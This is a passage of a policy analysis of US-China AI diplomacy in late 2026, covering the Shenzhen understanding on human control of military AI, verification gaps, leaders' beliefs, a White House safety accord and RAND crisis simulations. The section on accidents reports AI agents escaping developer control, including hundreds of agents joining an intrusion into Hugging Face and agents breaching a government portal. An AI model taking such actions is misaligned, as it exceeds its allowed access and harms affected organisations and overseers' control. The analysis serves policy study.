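Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This agreement is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no specific military limits.

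TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The rule might require a human to approve every strike, or it might only require an officer to approve a whole operation in advance. A rival would find it hard to check either version because the evidence would be inside secret military software.

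In Shenzhen, Trump also told Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he said superintelligence had some bad elements that needed careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's calls for international cooperation and open-source AI. Xi sounds friendlier to international rules, but his policy would also conflict with a halt, because he wants developing countries to have greater access to advanced models, and once a developer releases a model openly, no government can withdraw it.

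The dialogue's November round came after the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, as part of their trade consultations. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments use the round to discuss a more ambitious subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Common rules on this could make AI safer, but a company could meet them and still use an unreleased model to automate its research. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had tariffs to settle, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

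### How far this is from a limit

The two governments had agreed on very little of what a halt would require by the time their leaders left Shenzhen.

| Part of an agreement | MIRI's draft | The United States and China, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10^24 operations | No limit on development; an unwritten understanding about military use |
| Verification | Chip registers and foreign inspectors | None; plans to exchange testing methods |
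| Response to violations | Sanctions, then force as a last resort | None; a planned channel for warnings |
| Reason to join | Safety, and access to chips under supervision | Fear of accidents, while chip restrictions continue |

The understanding about military decisions restricts how armies use AI, so either country could build a superintelligence and still comply, as long as a person approved the system's major military actions. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and a country running a successful secret project might never have an incident it wanted to report.

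The talks could still be a first step. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the incident channel would fit that stage. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. But they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and each could detect explosions in the atmosphere without the other's help. Washington and Beijing haven't begun to negotiate a limit on training, and neither can see how the other is using its chips.

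Both governments could take a more substantial step by registering their largest data centres and letting the other side check a few of them. This would test whether inspectors could distinguish training from ordinary use without stealing secrets, though it wouldn't limit development. The work could take a long time. START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and its inspectors had to count missiles, which are much easier to recognise than a forbidden training run. If takeoff lasted only a year or two, governments would need most of the inspection system ready before it began.

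## How beliefs and domestic politics shape the choice

Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to regard superintelligence as science fiction, since it is only a theoretical possibility and nobody has experience of dealing with it. Governments whose leaders see it that way are unlikely to build an inspection system for it. Two states with equally good chips, weapons and spies could therefore respond very differently to the same rival, depending on what their leaders believe and whose advice they take.

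### What leaders believe and what they will risk

Leaders disagree about whether superintelligence is possible and how soon it might arrive. Those who take it seriously can still disagree about whether it would let one country dominate the others and whether people could control it, and their likely response depends on what they believe about each.

| | Expects people to keep control | Fears losing control |
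|---|---|---|
| Doubts that it would be decisive | Treats AI as an ordinary industry | Wants safety rules and accident reports |
| Expects it to be decisive | Races, or considers force if the race looks lost | Wants a joint halt, but greatly fears a rival that refuses one |

Rendall and colleagues think complacency about superintelligence may reduce the risk of preventive war, because a government that sees nothing unusual in a rival's data centres has no reason to bomb them. But complacency also leaves the government unprepared for AI that escapes control. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

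Leaders who agree about the facts may still accept very different risks. Hendrycks et al., quoted by Rendall et al., recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

Suppose a leader values winning the race with AI under control at 100, second place at 80, and an uncontrolled AI at 0. If racing guaranteed first place, this leader should race as long as the risk of losing control was below 20%. A leader who valued second place at only 20 should accept any risk below 80%.

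Leaders who distrust the rival's safety work will find racing even more attractive. If the more cautious leader thinks the rival has a 30% chance of losing control of its own AI, second place is worth only 0.7 × 80 = 56, and racing seems worthwhile at any risk below 44%. Warnings about unsafe AI could therefore encourage a race if each government applied them mainly to the other's laboratories.

Caution has to be widespread to do much good. If five developers each had an independent 20% chance of judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be about 67%. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone.

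### Who advises them

A few advisers can have a large effect on policy while most politicians are paying little attention. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traces the American chip controls of October 2022 to several people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. The controls came a month before the release of ChatGPT, after which senior members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI.

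Companies also shape what officials believe. Rendall and colleagues report that the technology industry does much of the lobbying that promotes the idea of a race with China. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the need for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it, but officials have trouble checking it when the company holds most of the evidence.

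In January 2026, two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could threaten national security and global stability, though they considered the timing uncertain and the concept of AGI contested. A government that accepted this view could start preparing without first deciding whether AGI was near.

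### Washington's refusal to slow down

President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development. In September 2026 he said a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI, according to a New York Times report that Rendall and colleagues cite. When he and Xi agreed that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

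His administration has nevertheless asked companies to accept some controls. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to scrutinize advanced models before release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They promised to monitor models during training and use, to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, and to submit to outside checks. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing".

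On 3 December, officials and the six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) set dates for some of these promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal controls in place and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

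The accord could give Washington better information, but it doesn't limit how fast a company develops AI. Each company hires its own auditor, and if the government never sees the audit results, it still won't be able to show a foreign rival what its companies are doing.

Justice Department guidance may give companies a legal reason to adopt controls on AI agents and independent testing. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors will consider both when they review a company's compliance programme. The department's new AI task force also aims to protect American leadership from misuse of AI by foreign states, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). So the department seems to see policing AI companies as compatible with helping them stay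 ahead of foreign rivals.

More rules may follow. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. The conservative website RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the force has asked the president's science advisers to study three areas:

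- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- model control and accountability

A study of model control could lead to strict rules, but none of the three topics is the pace of development.

A government can refuse to slow down without running a coordinated race. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government fully committed to racing would hardly have loosened its controls to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* attributes the tighter chip rules of November 2026 to divisions within the administration, and says Beijing therefore wants to preserve its relationship with Trump himself. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office, so his friendship with Xi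 is a poor basis for a promise about AI that arrives after his term.

Voters may also draw a president's attention to subjects other than AI. The Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, particularly in farming states. The consultant George Chen says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that a farm trade deal would be easier than one on AI or chips and could help Trump at home. Such a deal might build trust between the American and Chinese governments, but it would also let them show progress without settling the harder questions about AI.

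### Whether China is racing

Public evidence suggests China's leaders care more about using AI than about reaching superintelligence first. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to exploit AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. *American Affairs* similarly finds that perhaps the most influential view in China treats AI much like electricity.

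A competing Chinese view favours "embodied AI", which learns from the physical world through robots and self-driving cars. The approach appears in recent national documents, including the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan. Its supporters tend to doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, so they may be less alarmed than Americans by a rival's very large data centre.

American companies are also spending far more than Chinese ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) puts the 2026 AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Rendall and colleagues add that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

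The main evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. According to the newsletter High Capacity, many of the country's leading AI executives openly say they are pursuing AGI, including DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, who met Xi in 2025. A company could make a breakthrough before Beijing had decided whether it wanted one, and the government might then support the project or take it over. Washington could therefore be falsely reassured if it looks only at official strategy.

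Official silence is also fairly weak evidence, because a government with a secret project wouldn't announce it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is racing. If a racing government would stay silent half the time, and one that wasn't racing 90% of the time, silence lowers the probability only to about 19%:

(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 19%

CNAS considers both kinds of evidence and calls China's approach a messy and still-developing mix. That seems more accurate than either a determined race or a lack of interest. As Rendall and colleagues warn, Beijing could also change its mind if it comes to believe that the United States is racing against it.

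Translation adds to the uncertainty. High Capacity finds that Chinese policy documents use the terms for AGI and ordinary AI almost interchangeably, so an American analyst could mistake an industrial software plan for a superintelligence project. Chinese analysts now face a similar problem, because Trump has ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence".

### Whether accidents change policy

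In July 2026, nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, which gave governments a concrete example of AI escaping its developer's control. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website.

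American officials responded mainly by holding the developers responsible. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying on 17 October, about AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making companies report incidents, and said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems.

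The incidents probably influenced what the new measures cover. In the accord, companies promise to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access, which is what OpenAI's agents did. Paul Triolo likewise sees an AI agent breaking into websites in either country as a likely reason to use the US-China incident channel. But the intrusion wasn't the only cause of the measures, because the administration had already begun to act on cybersecurity risks in June and pressure for regulation was growing for other reasons.

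The incident didn't persuade Washington to slow development. The known damage was limited, which made it easier to treat the agents as a faulty product. Officials who already feared a permanent loss of control could see the incident as an early warning, while those who mainly feared China could conclude that American companies needed better security so they could continue development.

A more destructive accident might change more minds, but it could also start a conflict. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A country that couldn't tell which it had suffered might retaliate for an accident. Sisson says news of an incident that affected nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

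A rival can draw two lessons even from a correctly explained accident. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that OpenAI had failed to contain its agents, which is a reason to slow down. It also showed that hundreds of agents could work together on a cyberattack, which could persuade a military that it needs such agents too.

### What players do in simulations

RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI to study how American officials might respond to advanced AI. Players take the roles of the president's senior national security officials. They discuss a crisis in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser, then recommend what the president should do.

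*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had asked for government support after crossing a threshold it claimed was AGI.

Players had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American development. They also discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

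The players' beliefs affected their advice. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China or accelerate American work. Players who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

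Because all the players faced the same scenario, these differences are good evidence that facts about a rival don't determine the response. The differences don't prove that beliefs caused every choice, since someone who already favoured confrontation might have emphasised the beliefs that supported it. The exercise simulated only the American government, so it can't show how Chinese leaders would have reacted to the players' decisions.

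Other scenarios in the series begin with an accident or misuse. In an *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs in which rogue AI agents carried out a global cyberattack, a premise that has become more plausible since the Hugging Face intrusion. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises about an AI-designed virus that escaped and caused a pandemic. Their 119 participants included senior government officials, so some had experience with the kinds of decisions they were simulating.

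Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of people who, over four years, ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a separate exercise about possible AI futures. They report that AI races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of states. But a game's designers decide how dangerous a race will be and what cooperation can achieve, so the games are better evidence of how players behave under those assumptions than of whether the assumptions are true.

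Two Moonshots is also limited by having only six groups. Even if all six had recommended the same policy and were a random sample of possible groups, one could be 95% confident only that more than about 61% of such groups would recommend it. Real presidents also have to deal with donors, voters and companies, and would have to live with the results of a war.

Richard Girven, who works on the RAND exercises, says they are meant to prepare people, not to predict what people will do. The exercises can reveal a missing plan or a question that no participant can answer. In Two Moonshots, for example, the government had difficulty judging technical claims. Officials could start to address this problem without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

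### Whether to inform leaders

Better-informed leaders may be more careful, but Burdette and Demelash's findings suggest they may also see more reason to attack. Import AI describes this as a dilemma for AI policy specialists, who can either explain the full importance of powerful AI to politicians or mostly keep quiet and hope the machines create stability when they arrive.

Silence from specialists would no longer keep politicians from hearing that AI brings power. Trump already says that whoever wins AI wins, and companies have told officials for years about the advantages of being first. If specialists stopped talking to politicians, those politicians would hear less about how AI might escape control, or why an attack on a rival's project might fail.

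A briefing's effect therefore depends on whether it covers the cost of war as well as the risk of decline. In the earlier example of preventive war, a leader who saw a 31% chance of permanent decline would attack if war cost 0.1 a year but not if it cost more than about 0.23. A briefing that raised the estimate of decline from 10% to 31% and left out the cost could lead a peaceful leader to attack. If it also showed that war would probably cost 0.3 a year, the leader would hold back despite being more worried about the rival.

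A leader who fears losing control of a superintelligence might still attack a rival's project, believing it dangerous to everyone. This fear is most useful for keeping the peace when the leading state shares it, because that state is then more willing to accept inspections. If only the lagging state is afraid, it may conclude that force is the only way to stop a reckless rival.

Informing both governments at the same time would reduce this danger. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic aim for the US-China talks is a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. Each side could learn from such a conversation whether the other was frightened enough to consider a limit, without either having to accept one.
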